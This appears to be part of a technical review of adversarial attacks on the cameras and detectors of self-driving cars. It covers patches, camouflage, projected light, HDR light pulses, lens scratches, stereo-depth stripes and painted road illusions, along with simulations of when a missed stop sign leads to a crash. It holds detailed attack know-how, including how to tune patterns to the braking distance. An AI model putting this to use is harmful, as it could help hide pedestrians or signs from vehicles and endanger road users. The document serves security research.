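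An object's size in the image also matters. When Wu and colleagues pasted three stop-sign patterns into the frames of a car's approach, the detector still found the sign from far away. It began to miss the sign only within a certain distance, and even there it found the sign occasionally. The car's tracker would therefore already have stored the sign when the attack took effect, but it would have no record of a person with a patch who stepped out within that distance.

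### Detectors that build a view from above

The planner needs an object's position on the road, which a flat box in an image does not give. Many newer systems therefore merge the images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid of the ground around the car. A network first extracts features from each image. BEVDet, a widely used design, estimates how far away each part of the image is and places its features in the matching grid cell. BEVFormer, also widely used, starts from each cell and looks up the features at the places in the images where that cell would appear. In both, the last part of the network uses the grid to produce three-dimensional boxes, each with a position, a size and a heading.

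In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) attacked such detectors without touching the target. They inserted a patterned cylinder about two metres tall next to vehicles in nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded with six cameras covering all directions around the car. They used 28,130 moments from the recordings to compute one pattern for all scenes, and tested it on 6,019 others. Their software drew the cylinder in the correct perspective for each camera and removed any part that a nearer object would cover.

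They first inserted a plain grey cylinder, which deals with the problem of the missing blank patch. If the detector finds N₀ vehicles with the grey cylinder in place and N₁ with the patterned one, then

attack success rate = 1 − N₁/N₀

The grey cylinder alone lowered BEVDet's mAP from 0.309 to 0.275, and the pattern lowered it further, to 0.160. A vehicle counted as found only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by more than a set fraction. That fraction is the shared part of the two boxes divided by everything they cover together. The rates below are for detectors whose internals the attacker knew:

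| Detector | Required overlap 0.3 | Required overlap 0.5 | Required overlap 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 45.4% | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| BEVDet4D, which also uses earlier frames | 43.8% | 50.1% | 58.6% |
| BEVFormer | 24.5% | 32.2% | 46.7% |
| GeoBEV, trained with lidar data | 44.7% | 51.2% | 57.9% |

Earlier frames barely helped BEVDet4D, probably because the cylinder stands still and appears in those frames too. Lidar data during training did not help GeoBEV. Inserting the cylinder carelessly can inflate the results. When Li and colleagues let the cylinder show through objects that should have covered it, the rate for BEVDet at an overlap of 0.3 rose from 45.4% to 61.3%.

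The quarter to a half of vehicles counted in these rates may include some that the detector still reported, but in the wrong place. Suppose the box around a car 4.5 m long slides straight forwards or backwards. Its overlap with the true box falls below 0.7 after 0.8 m, below 0.5 after 1.5 m and below 0.3 after 2.4 m, so even at the most lenient setting an attack can count as successful when the box is only a couple of metres out of place. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² to stop exactly at a box that is 2.4 m too far away, it hits the real vehicle at 5.4 m/s. In practice, planners leave a gap, and the detector gets further chances to correct the position.

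Under attack, BEVFormer apparently still reported many of the cars, but in the wrong place. The nuScenes benchmark accepts a box if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre, and calculates a separate average precision (AP) for tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. With a tolerance of 0.5 m, the attack more than halved BEVFormer's AP for cars, from 0.18 to 0.08. With a tolerance of 4 m, the AP fell only from 0.84 to 0.68. Li and colleagues describe the 0.5 m figure as the score for cars within half a metre of the sensor, which seems to be a misreading.

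For a sudden hazard, the most important result is that the attack was far weaker close to the car, although Li and colleagues call it consistent across distances. At an overlap of 0.3, the success rate against BEVDet was 36.6% for vehicles up to 20 m away, 78.1% from 20 to 40 m and 92.9% from 40 to 60 m. A nearby vehicle fills more of the image, which gives the detector more evidence to counteract the pattern. A car at 30 mph can stop in about 19 m, so the weaker effect at close range may leave it enough time. At 45 mph it needs about 40 m, so it has to detect the vehicle at a distance where most attacks succeeded.

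The main tests also used up to 15 cylinders per scene, each beside a vehicle. With the cylinders fully visible, a single one at a random spot 7 to 27 m from the car had a success rate of 17.5%, and ten had 79.3%. A cylinder can work without touching its target. One designed to stand half a metre away had a success rate of 40.4% at 3 m. But an attacker with one object would have to know roughly where the vehicle was going to stop.

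Almost all of the effect came from the cylinder's colours. Changing only the colours lowered BEVDet's mAP by 0.13, while changing only the shape lowered it by about 0.01. The pattern computed for BEVFormer came to resemble a pedestrian, although it was not designed to. Li and colleagues suspect that the detectors have learned misleading associations between objects that often appear together. Saha and colleagues had earlier found a similar reliance on surroundings in detectors that output two-dimensional boxes.

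An attacker who doesn't know which detector they are attacking does worse. The cylinder designed for BEVDet reduced BEVFormer's mAP from 0.340 to 0.283, whereas one designed for BEVFormer reduced it to 0.165. The BEVFormer cylinder transferred better, and had more than half as much effect on BEVDet as a cylinder designed for BEVDet.

### Camouflage over the whole vehicle

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, covered the target itself, an Audi E-Tron, with a pattern. They worked with images from the driving simulator CARLA instead of recorded ones, because the simulator can produce the same scene with and without the car. Their method compares the features in the bird's-eye-view grid for the two versions:

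L = average of |B_with − B_without| over the cells around the car

The attacker changes the paint to minimize L, so that the grid resembles the one for an empty road. L must include only nearby cells because the car affects only about 3% of the grid. When Lyu and colleagues averaged over the whole grid, the attack had almost no effect. An attack on the final detection scores was little more effective.

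The researchers optimised the camouflage pattern on 2,500 sets of images and tested it on 500. BEVFormer's average precision (AP) for the car fell from 0.618 with normal paint to 0.191 with the camouflage. An earlier method that used small patches lowered it only to 0.601. The camouflage also worked against detectors that weren't used to design it, although the AP of the smallest one fell much less, from 0.514 to 0.381. It even worked against networks that mark the area covered by vehicles instead of drawing boxes.

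The simulated images differed greatly from real ones. BEVFormer, trained on real images, had an AP of only 0.309 for the normally painted car in the simulator, so the team first retrained each detector on 500 simulated samples. They also tested photographs of a real car with the printed camouflage. Four detectors missed between 42% and 64% of the cars they had detected in normal paint, though there were only 150 samples for each paint scheme.

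The camouflage worked best at close range, the opposite of the cylinder. Averaged over six viewing directions, BEVFormer's AP was 0.16 at 10 m, 0.31 at 15 m, 0.33 at 25 m and 0.21 at 40 m. Lyu and colleagues explain that the fine pattern blurs with distance, which weakens the attack, and that the detector performs poorly at long range even without the camouflage. Up close, the pattern is sharp and covers everything the detector could otherwise recognise, whereas a cylinder leaves the vehicle itself unchanged. The results varied widely with viewing direction. At 15 m, AP ranged from 0.13 to 0.64, and the highest value was no lower than with normal paint. Each combination of angle and distance had only 40 samples, so the individual figures are rough.

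The hidden object in all of these bird's-eye-view tests was a vehicle. A broken-down car with such camouflage, or with a patterned object beside it, would be a real road hazard. Researchers have done much less work on hiding pedestrians, such as one who steps out from behind a stopped car.

### Debris and lost cargo

Detectors usually have no class for a ladder that has fallen off a van, so there is no "ladder" score for an attacker to lower. To find such objects, some systems search the road for anything that doesn't belong there. They build on semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel a label such as "road", "car" or "person". Most networks for street scenes choose from the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street images. Anomaly segmentation also gives each pixel a score, which should be high if none of the classes fits.

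The simplest score measures the network's doubt:

s = 1 − max p_c

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. If it is 95% sure that a pixel is road, s is 0.05. If it divides the probability evenly among the 19 classes, s is 0.95. The weakness of this method is that networks are often confident about things they have never encountered. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, give examples in which a segmentation network labelled clearly visible obstacles as road.

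One remedy is to train the network on unrelated objects as well, so that it spreads its probability over all classes when shown them. Lis and colleagues instead used a program that cuts out one square of road after another and fills each with a plausible continuation of the surrounding surface, which removes any obstacle inside the square. A second network then compares the original with the filled-in version and marks the important differences, while ignoring harmless ones such as imperfectly redrawn lane markings. The team trained this second network on images in which they had moved people, vehicles and traffic signs onto the road.

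Lost and Found was the first of the standard test sets for this task. It contains images recorded from a car in Germany as it approached lost cargo on streets and in car parks. Obstacles make up 0.12% of the pixels in its test set. The average obstacle covers 0.08% of the image, about 1,700 pixels at the usual resolution of 2,048 by 1,024, or a square 41 pixels wide. Fishyscapes, a later benchmark, took 100 validation and 275 test images from Lost and Found and removed those with familiar objects such as people. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, criticised Lost and Found for repeatedly showing the same objects, with only nine unfamiliar ones in the test set.

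Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, tried to correct this with two new sets of images:

| Test set | Images | Kinds of object | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,203 | 9 | 0.12% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 26 | 13.8% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 31 | 0.12% |

RoadAnomaly21 contains unfamiliar things anywhere in the scene, such as animals and unusual vehicles. RoadObstacle21 contains objects on the road ahead, such as tree stumps, sleighs and stuffed toys, some of them at night or in snow. The distinction matters because a hazard can be familiar. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fallen tree, which a network may correctly label as vegetation although the tree is blocking the road.

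Even without an attack, these systems missed many of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21. When an overlap of just over a quarter was enough to count as a detection, the method with the best overall score, which used unrelated objects in training, missed 136 obstacles and raised 151 false alarms. The erase-and-compare method missed only 79 but raised 580 false alarms. The simple doubt score missed 255 and raised 1,494. These results are from 2021, but *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) still used RoadObstacle21 and a cleaned version of Lost and Found to compare the best methods.

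### Attacks on debris, pothole and cone detection

Published tests of attacks on these systems seem to be extremely rare. There is apparently no published success rate for hiding lost cargo from an anomaly-segmentation system to compare with the figures for stop signs and cars.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary segmentation. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, used a stronger combination of attacks to retest well-known networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Most were far more sensitive to tiny image changes than earlier tests had suggested. Newer segmentation networks for driving mostly use transformers, a different architecture, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists their robustness as an open problem. There is even less work on off-road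 driving. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), researchers have put great effort into recognising paths, trees and plants, but little into protecting those systems from attack.

To defeat the doubt score, an attacker has to make the network confident that the pixels on a fallen box are road. This may be harder in practice than hiding a stop sign, even though the score depends on the same probabilities as ordinary segmentation and so looks easy to attack in principle. A distant box offers only a small area for a pattern, and a garish pattern is itself unfamiliar on the road, so the system should flag it. The erase-and-compare method has a further advantage because it erases the pattern along with the box. An attacker could still target the network that compares the two images, or put the pattern on the road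 beside the box, where it might spoil the filling-in. These are conjectures that still need to be tested.

Potholes and traffic cones are in a similar position. *Pothole Detection and Recognition based on Transfer Learning* (2025) is typical of recent work. It aims to find potholes accurately against different backgrounds and does not consider an attacker. The tools for attacking cone detection already exist, because nuScenes labels cones as a separate class and the methods that hide vehicles could target them instead. Missing a cone can be serious if the cone closes off a lane where people are working.

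### From a stored image to a moving car

A pattern in a stored image has exactly the colours that the attacker computed, but printing inks cannot reproduce all of them. Li and colleagues therefore designed a printable version of their cylinder. When they inserted it digitally, it was almost as effective as the original, with BEVDet's mAP at 0.137 compared with 0.130 for the original. When they printed it and photographed it beside real vehicles, it could still displace or remove bounding boxes, but the effect was weaker, which they attribute mainly to the printed colours.

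Most image collections also leave out the movement between one frame and the next. COCO has only single photographs, and nuScenes has labels for just two moments a second, between which a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 m. A success rate measured on such images does not show how the errors are distributed over time. If a patch hides people in 69% of photographs, it might hide each person in a random 69% of frames. Apollo's tracker, which waits for four detections in a row, would then confirm only about 3% of people within the seven frames available when a pedestrian appears 20 m ahead of a car at 30 mph. If the patch instead hides 69% of people in every frame and the rest in none, the tracker would confirm the other 31% after four frames. An attack that moves a vehicle's box a little further in every frame could also do harm, even though each error looks minor on its own.

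Experiments on recorded images can't capture the effect of braking, because the images follow the route and speed of the original drive. If an attack hides a stopped lorry for half a second, the next image is the same whether or not the car has started to brake.

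## Tests with real objects and real cameras

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any adversarial pattern could still work when printed and filmed by a real camera from the changing viewpoint of a moving car. For a year, two groups tested this on stop signs.

### The dispute over stop signs, 2017–2018

Four researchers at the University of Illinois started the dispute when they argued, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, that changes in distance and angle disrupt adversarial patterns. Soon after, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) presented black and white stickers that worked despite such changes. They computed the stickers from photographs of a real sign at many distances and angles, and shaped them to look like graffiti. In the laboratory, they photographed the altered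 sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 m away and up to 60° to the side. A network labelled it "speed limit 45" every time. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it from about 75 m away at up to 20 mph. The network gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames, and it never mislabelled an unaltered sign.

However, this network was a classifier for 17 types of road sign, and the researchers had cropped every image to the sign by hand. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as reliably as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to the cropping. A close crop, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, shows the sign at the same size whether it is 3 m or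 12 m away, which removes most of the variation caused by distance. A detector has to locate the sign, and its boxes are rarely centred exactly, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing. A detector also works with more pixels and uses the sign's surroundings.

Eykholt and colleagues tested the effect of cropping by choosing the crops partly at random. On average, the stickers still produced the intended label in 70% of images, and a wrong label of any kind in 90%. Careful cropping therefore explained only part of the classifier's failure, but the test did not show that a detector would also fail.

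The sceptics had claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, and by December 2017 both groups had done so. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) printed three patterns that each covered a whole stop sign, and filmed them from a passing car. Faster R-CNN detected the first two signs in 65% and 43% of frames, about as often as an ordinary sign nearby (58% and 48%). Only the third pattern, which was far more extreme, clearly reduced detection. Faster R-CNN detected that sign in 37% of frames and the ordinary sign in 74%, even though the ordinary sign was smaller and so should have been harder to detect.

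Most of that effect disappeared at close range. The detector found the third sign in 16% of frames at long and medium distances, but in 81% when the sign was near. Lu and colleagues also tried changing only part of the sign, as a sticker would, but this rarely worked.

The other group had more success with stickers. Their *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) reported that small stickers could fool YOLO, and Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) measured how often such attacks worked in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Outdoors, a poster over the whole sign made YOLO v2 miss it in 72.5% of frames, and two rectangular stickers did so in 63.5%. The stickers worked badly once the sign began to leave the picture. When the researchers ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not designed the patterns to fool, the rates fell to 40.2%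 for the poster and 18.9% for the stickers.

Filming began only 9 m from the sign. With a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within 9 m only if its speed is below about 20 mph. At higher speeds, the car would already be too close to stop before the sign when filming began.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) set up a printed sign beside a genuine one in a car park and drove towards both from about 60 m away at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN found the genuine sign in every frame. Across three videos with three different patterns, it recognised the printed sign in only one of 1,217 frames. It detected nothing there in 859 frames, and labelled the sign as a person or a sports ball in most of the others.

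These were the strongest outdoor results of the dispute, but the attack had limits. In a separate indoor test, the detector recognised all three signs from 60° to the side, because the optimisation had not included such steep angles. The patterns also transferred poorly to other detectors, and six of seven still found one of the signs in all 15 indoor photographs.

By mid-2018, experiments had shown that a printed pattern can hide a sign from a detector throughout an approach, at least if the attacker knows the detector's internals and can alter most of the sign. Sceptics were right that this takes large, visible changes and that tests on cropped images don't reliably predict how detectors behave. Neither they nor the researchers who designed the attacks had shown that a car would drive past the sign. Eykholt and colleagues noted that a real system would generally act on what it detected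 in a majority of frames.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised much the same objection as Nick Frosst, that there are easier ways to disable a stop sign. It added that designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind. A car can use a map to make up for a missing sign, but no map shows a person standing between two parked vans.

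### How the effect changes with distance

In the outdoor test in *AdROD*, Wu and colleagues attached a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m. They reported the failures of an undefended YOLO detector by distance:

| Distance to the sign | Attack success rate (share of frames) | Highest speed from which the car can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20–12 m | 0% | 31 mph |
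| 12–8 m | 78% | 23 mph |
| 8–4 m | 100% | 18 mph |
| 4–1 m | 46% | 12 mph |

The last column is a calculation, not part of the test. It assumes that the car starts to react at the far end of each band, then brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay.

Wu and colleagues explain that the camera could not capture the pattern well enough beyond 12 m. Suppose a camera covers an angle of 75° and the detector receives an image 640 pixels wide. A sign 0.75 m across then takes up 16 pixels at 20 m, 26 at 12 m and 78 at 4 m. Sixteen pixels are enough to show a red shape with a pale band across it, but too few to show a fine pattern clearly. The attack also weakened very close to the sign, because the attacker averages over the views that matter most, and few of those were extreme close-ups.

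This attack would begin too late against a car travelling at 30 mph. The car needs 19 m to stop, and the detector found the sign in every frame between 20 and 12 m away. The camera captures about 12 frames over that distance, which is plenty for a tracker to confirm the sign.

At 15 mph the attack is more likely to work. The car needs less than 6 m to stop, so it might not yet be braking when the detector begins to miss the sign. The detector misses the sign 12 times in a row during the 0.6 s the car takes to drive from 8 m to 4 m. Apollo's tracker drops an object after six misses, so it would drop the sign. The outcome then depends on whether the planner has already committed to stopping.

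A hazard that first appears within 12 m has no such history of detections. At 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo car before the collision in Santa Monica, a car needs about 7 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, the detector has 0.4 s, or seven frames, to find them in time. If a patch on the pedestrian worked as well as this one did on the sign at 12 to 8 m, the detector would find them in only one or two of those frames. A patch on a pedestrian would probably work less well, because clothes fold and people turn.

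The 12 m limit applies to one combination of patch, camera and detector. The attack in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* fooled its target detector at 20 and 25 m, and Chen and colleagues' signs worked from much further away. Lu and colleagues' most extreme pattern worked at long range but largely failed close up. An attacker can evidently shift the effective range, but covering every distance with one pattern is hard.

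Wu and colleagues also tested their attack under less controlled conditions, in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party. A car with a wide-angle camera passed the altered sign at 20 km/h, and the organisers gave them the recordings afterwards. Two versions of the patch fooled the undefended detector in 76% and 72% of frames. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 29 and 32 frames, so the difference between them means little, but the attack still worked with a camera that the researchers did not control.

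### Hiding hazards with light

An attacker can use light to change a sign's appearance without leaving anything on it. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of ten years of physical attacks, describes an early example called SLAP (Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations), which uses a projector to shine a computed pattern onto an object. The attacker needs a clear view of the object and power for the projector, but no access to the car, and can switch the pattern off as soon as the car has passed.

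Daylight is the main obstacle to projector attacks, because a projector can only add light. A 3,000-lumen projector lighting one square metre adds 3,000 lux, while direct sunlight provides about 100,000. The method is therefore suited to dusk, night and deep shade. Shadow attacks need strong sunlight, because the attacker works by blocking the sun from part of a sign. The shadow also moves during the day. Both methods suit fixed objects, since hiding a pedestrian who steps into the road would require a projector to follow them.

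Other attacks aim light at the camera or exploit the way it records an image. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists lasers timed to match a sensor that reads its image line by line, synchronised arrays of LEDs, and pulses that change the apparent colour of a traffic light. Some attacks also reflect infrared light off signs. People can't see infrared, but some cameras record it.

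*Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes an attack on cameras with high dynamic range (HDR). When a car leaves a tunnel or drives into low sun, a single exposure would leave parts of the picture black or white. Many HDR cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths and merge them. The merging method is based on constant lighting, under which each part of the sensor should collect four times as much light in an exposure four times as long.

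A pulse of light that falls mainly within the longer exposure breaks that ratio. The camera then merges inconsistent images, and the result can be darker than it should be, even though the attacker added light. One likely reason is that the software discards the overexposed long image, the only one that properly recorded the dark parts of the scene.

A pedestrian in dark clothes could disappear from such an image without a pattern near them. The attacker would need a line of sight to the camera and a light that pulses at the right moment, but would not need to know which detector the car uses. A car could check for images that darken abruptly. Turning HDR off is a poor remedy because the camera then performs worse at night and when facing bright light. In many cars, the owner cannot turn it off because it is part of the sensor or its built-in processing.

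### Putting a hazard at the wrong distance

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, made stereo cameras misjudge distances with simple repeating patterns, such as stripes, and needed no machine learning to design them. A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions and calculates distance from

D = fB/d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the two lenses, and d is the disparity, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the images. To find d, the software searches one image for the best match to a small area of the other. On a regularly striped surface, several positions spaced one stripe width apart match almost equally well. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the vulnerability to how the camera divides the scene into pixels and how calibration aligns the two images, both of which can affect the match.

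A matching error of a few pixels can change the estimated distance by meters. With a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 0.12 m apart, an object 10 m away has a disparity of 8.4 pixels. If the software underestimates the disparity by 3 pixels, it places the object at 15.6 m. An overestimate of 3 pixels would place it at 7.4 m. Underestimating the disparity therefore causes a larger distance error than overestimating it by the same amount.

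The real-world tests showed the same asymmetry. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the attack could make obstacles appear up to 20 m too far away or 12 m too near. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also tested a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo images with lidar. Neural networks for stereo depth have a similar weakness, so replacing the older matching software with one does not remove the problem.

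In a test under real driving conditions, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulation, the attack was feasible at speeds up to 40 km/h. Sudden braking for a distant obstacle mainly endangers people in the vehicles behind.

The opposite error, in which an obstacle seems farther away than it is, would endanger whatever is in front of the car. A car at 40 km/h needs 13.6 m to stop. If an obstacle appears 15 m ahead and the camera measures its distance as 35 m for half a second, the car travels 5.6 m before it gets a correct reading, and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The attacker has to put the pattern where the hazard will appear and where both lenses can see it. An older attack, DoubleStar, instead aims two bright lights at the stereo camera.

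Many cars estimate distance from a single camera, without matching images. The neural network that does this relies on cues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground. According to He and colleagues, printed patches on vehicles in earlier work disturbed these cues enough to cause average distance errors of more than 6 m in video of real driving. These researchers scratched the camera's lens or its clear cover instead of altering the vehicle.

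A scratch scatters light from any small, bright source into a streak. If the source is a car's headlight, or sunlight glinting off its bodywork, the streak falls across the image of that car, and the network treats it as part of the scene. The attacker needs approximate details of the camera, a similar network to test scratches on first, and access to the camera while the car is parked or being serviced, but doesn't have to be present afterward. Earlier attacks put a translucent printed sticker on the lens, but a sticker affects every image and doesn't look like wear.

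He and colleagues first added simulated streaks to nuScenes recordings. With the best scratches, networks that estimate distance placed vehicles up to 32% too near or 36% too far away, both at night. Scratches in random positions shifted the average estimate by less than 8%. Networks that draw three-dimensional boxes were more stable, with shifts below 9%, but by day they missed 6 to 8% of vehicles. When tested on vehicles the attacker had not recorded, in new scenes with similar viewing angles and distances, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, depending on the network and the lighting.

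In the physical test, a white SUV drove towards two stationary cameras, one with a scratched cover and the other with a clean one. The scratch had the most effect when the SUV was 15 to 30 m away. In the strongest case, the estimated distance to the SUV was about 20 m through the clean cover and 26 m through the scratched one. When the SUV approached at night with its lights off, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by less than 2%, so the error must have come from the streak of light rather than a general loss of sharpness.

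At 30 mph, a car with that 6 m error would appear to have 7 m to spare when it had only 1 m. By the time the error faded, at about 15 m, the car could no longer stop in time. This assumes the scratch works equally well on a moving camera, which the test did not cover.

The scratch could also hide a vehicle completely. In another night-time test, with the SUV's headlights pointed straight at the cameras, the detector missed the SUV in every frame through the scratched cover and in 6% of frames through the clean one. With the headlights on high beam, it missed the SUV in every frame through both covers, so dazzling light alone can hide a vehicle. Pedestrians and fallen cargo have no headlights and usually reflect less sunlight, so a scratch would rarely affect their detection unless there was a bright light beside or behind them.

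### Inventing a hazard

Eykholt and colleagues made an early attempt at an appearing attack, with stickers on a wall and a cupboard. From within 3 m, YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs in 25 to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The rate varied with the size of the stickers, their surroundings and the movement of the camera. A projector can cause a similar error by displaying a picture of a sign, but the picture may fool people as well.

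Attacks on the road surface are more relevant to braking. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) designed posters that look like ordinary asphalt but make camera-based 3D detectors report objects where the posters lie. Earlier posters with the same purpose were conspicuous. The new method generates patterns that resemble a road surface, then adapts them to a particular scene. An attacker has to lay the poster on the road without being noticed, but does not need to touch any car. Other researchers have used three-dimensional objects, including 3D-printed ones designed to fool cameras and lidar at the same time.

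*PHANTOM* (2025) uses a much older trick. Street artists paint stretched pictures on the ground that look like solid objects from one particular spot. The length L of the picture follows from similar triangles:

L = dh/(H − h)

Here d is the distance from the camera to the near edge of the picture, h is the height of the imaginary object, and H is the height of the camera. The line from the camera over the top of this object must meet the road at the far end of the picture.

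The formula also shows the method's limits. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, an imaginary box 1 m high and 10 m away requires a picture 20 m long. As the box's height h approaches the camera's height H, the length grows without limit, so nobody can paint a standing adult for that camera. The illusion distorts as the car moves. If the box's sides look vertical from 10 m, its top looks 50% wider than its base from 20 m and 40% narrower from 5 m.

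Even so, the illusion does not have to last long. A tracker that confirms an object after four consecutive detections needs 0.2 s at 20 frames a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 m. A lidar sensor would measure a flat road at that spot, but a camera-only system would have to detect that the box changes shape as the car approaches.

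## Simulated drives with separate perception and planning: when a missed detection becomes a crash

To find out whether hiding a stop sign from the detector leads to a crash, researchers need to test the whole driving system. Crashing real cars is dangerous and expensive, so most researchers use closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated car's braking and steering change what it perceives next. The best-studied systems are modular, with separate programs for detection, tracking, planning and control. Each program can absorb an error from the one before it or pass it on.

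### Real signs and a simulated car

Wang and colleagues measured detection outdoors and simulated the steps that follow it. They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns, placed them beside a road and filmed them with a phone from 45 m to 4 m away, along the path a car would drive. They divided this approach into nine distance bands and ran the detectors on at least 400 frames from each. This gave a detection rate for each band, with and without the attack.

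They then drove a simulated car towards a simulated stop sign. In every frame, their software deleted the sign from the detector's output with the probability measured outdoors. For example, if an attack had succeeded in 60% of the frames from one band, the simulated car had a 60% chance of missing the sign in each frame in that band. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, then to a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot, a driver-assistance package. The car made ten runs at each speed from slightly different starting positions.

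Wang and colleagues tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and the car never crossed the stop line. Ten runs per setting are too few to rule out occasional failures. If the true violation rate were 20%, there would still be no violations in ten runs about 11% of the time.

The attack with the highest average success rate, 71%, had no effect at the distances where the car needs to detect the sign. At 25 mph, the car has to start braking about 10 m from the sign. Between 15 and 10 m, the detector (YOLO v2) found the altered sign in 76% of frames and the untouched sign in 71%. Between 20 and 15 m, it found the altered sign in 35% of frames and the untouched sign in 31%.

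The results for YOLO v2, an old detector, are hard to interpret at higher speeds. When Wang and colleagues later compared their attack with the published ones, they included only settings in which the car always stopped for an untouched sign, and left out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph. Yet their first set of results shows no violations at those speeds without an attack. At 35 mph the car must brake about 20 m from the sign, where YOLO v2 rarely detects it, so only the 25 mph result is convincing for that attack.

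### Why the tracker kept the sign

An attack on YOLO v3, a newer detector, reduced the detection rate from 80% to 38% of frames at 20 to 25 m, but only from 100% to 90.4% at 15 to 20 m. At 30 mph the car has to brake at about 15 m, and the camera takes about seven frames over the 5 m before that point.

Suppose the tracker already holds the sign and uses Apollo's rule, which drops an object after six misses in a row. Let q be the probability of a miss in one frame, R the number of misses the tracker tolerates before dropping an object, and n the number of frames. If each frame is independent of the others and n is no more than 2R, the probability of losing the sign is

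P = q^R · [1 + (n − R)(1 − q)]

The first term in the brackets covers a run of misses that starts in the first frame. The second covers runs that start later, each of which must follow a frame with a detection. With q = 0.096, R = 6 and n = 7, P is about 0.0000015, or one approach in 670,000. With Autoware's limit of five misses, P rises to about one in 44,000. A tracker that allows forty misses cannot lose the sign in seven frames.

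By the same reasoning, an attack must succeed in 89% of frames to have an even chance of causing six misses in six frames, and in 98% to have an even chance of causing forty in forty. The requirement of at least 98% in *ControlLoc* therefore applies to trackers with a long memory, and a lower rate is enough against Apollo's settings. Some commercial cars also remember a sign's location, which makes the sign even harder to hide.

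Consecutive frames are not independent, because they show almost the same view in the same light. If the pattern works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. A detection rate of 90.4% means an average of 0.67 misses in seven frames. The tracker would never lose the sign if those misses were spread evenly over all approaches, but it would lose the sign in about one approach in nine if they all came in runs of six, for example because the sun was at the right angle on certain days. The measured rate is compatible with either case, and with the one in 670,000 expected if frames were independent. Wang and colleagues' simulation could not show the effect of such runs because their software deleted detections independently in each frame.

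The calculation also assumes that the tracker has the sign when the car is 20 m away. Apollo's rule requires four detections in a row to add the sign, and the attack made this unlikely at 20 to 25 m. If the tracker starts without the sign at 25 m and the frames are independent, it fails to add the sign by 15 m in about 10% of approaches. The attack is therefore far more likely to stop the tracker from adding the sign in time than to make it drop the sign afterwards. Even at that 10% rate, ten runs would pass without a failure about a third of the time.

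### Designing the attack around the braking point

Wang and colleagues traced the failure of the earlier attacks to two choices in their design. Earlier researchers had given every size of the sign in a range equal weight, but a real camera does not record all sizes equally often. At constant speed v, a sign of height L at distance D has the image size s = fL/D, where f is the focal length. If the camera takes η frames a second and starts at distance D₀, the number of frames it has recorded by the time the sign reaches size s is

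F = (D₀ − fL/s) · η/v

The derivative of F with respect to s gives the number of frames recorded at each size, ηfL/(vs²). A distant sign grows slowly in the image, so a camera records four times as many frames when the sign is around 50 pixels in size as when it is around 100. The first change was to weight the sizes by 1/s².

The second change was to optimise the pattern only for distances that can affect the outcome. Beyond a certain distance the detector misses the sign anyway, and once the car is closer than its braking distance, it can no longer stop in time even if it detects the sign. Focusing on the range in between makes the attack stronger there. In a test run entirely in simulation, Wang and colleagues found that patterns optimised for signs of 30 to 100 pixels fooled YOLO v2 in 68% of frames at 10 to 15 m, while patterns optimised for signs of 30 to 416 pixels fooled it in none.

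They then printed signs with both changes, filmed them outdoors and repeated the simulated drives:

| Detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
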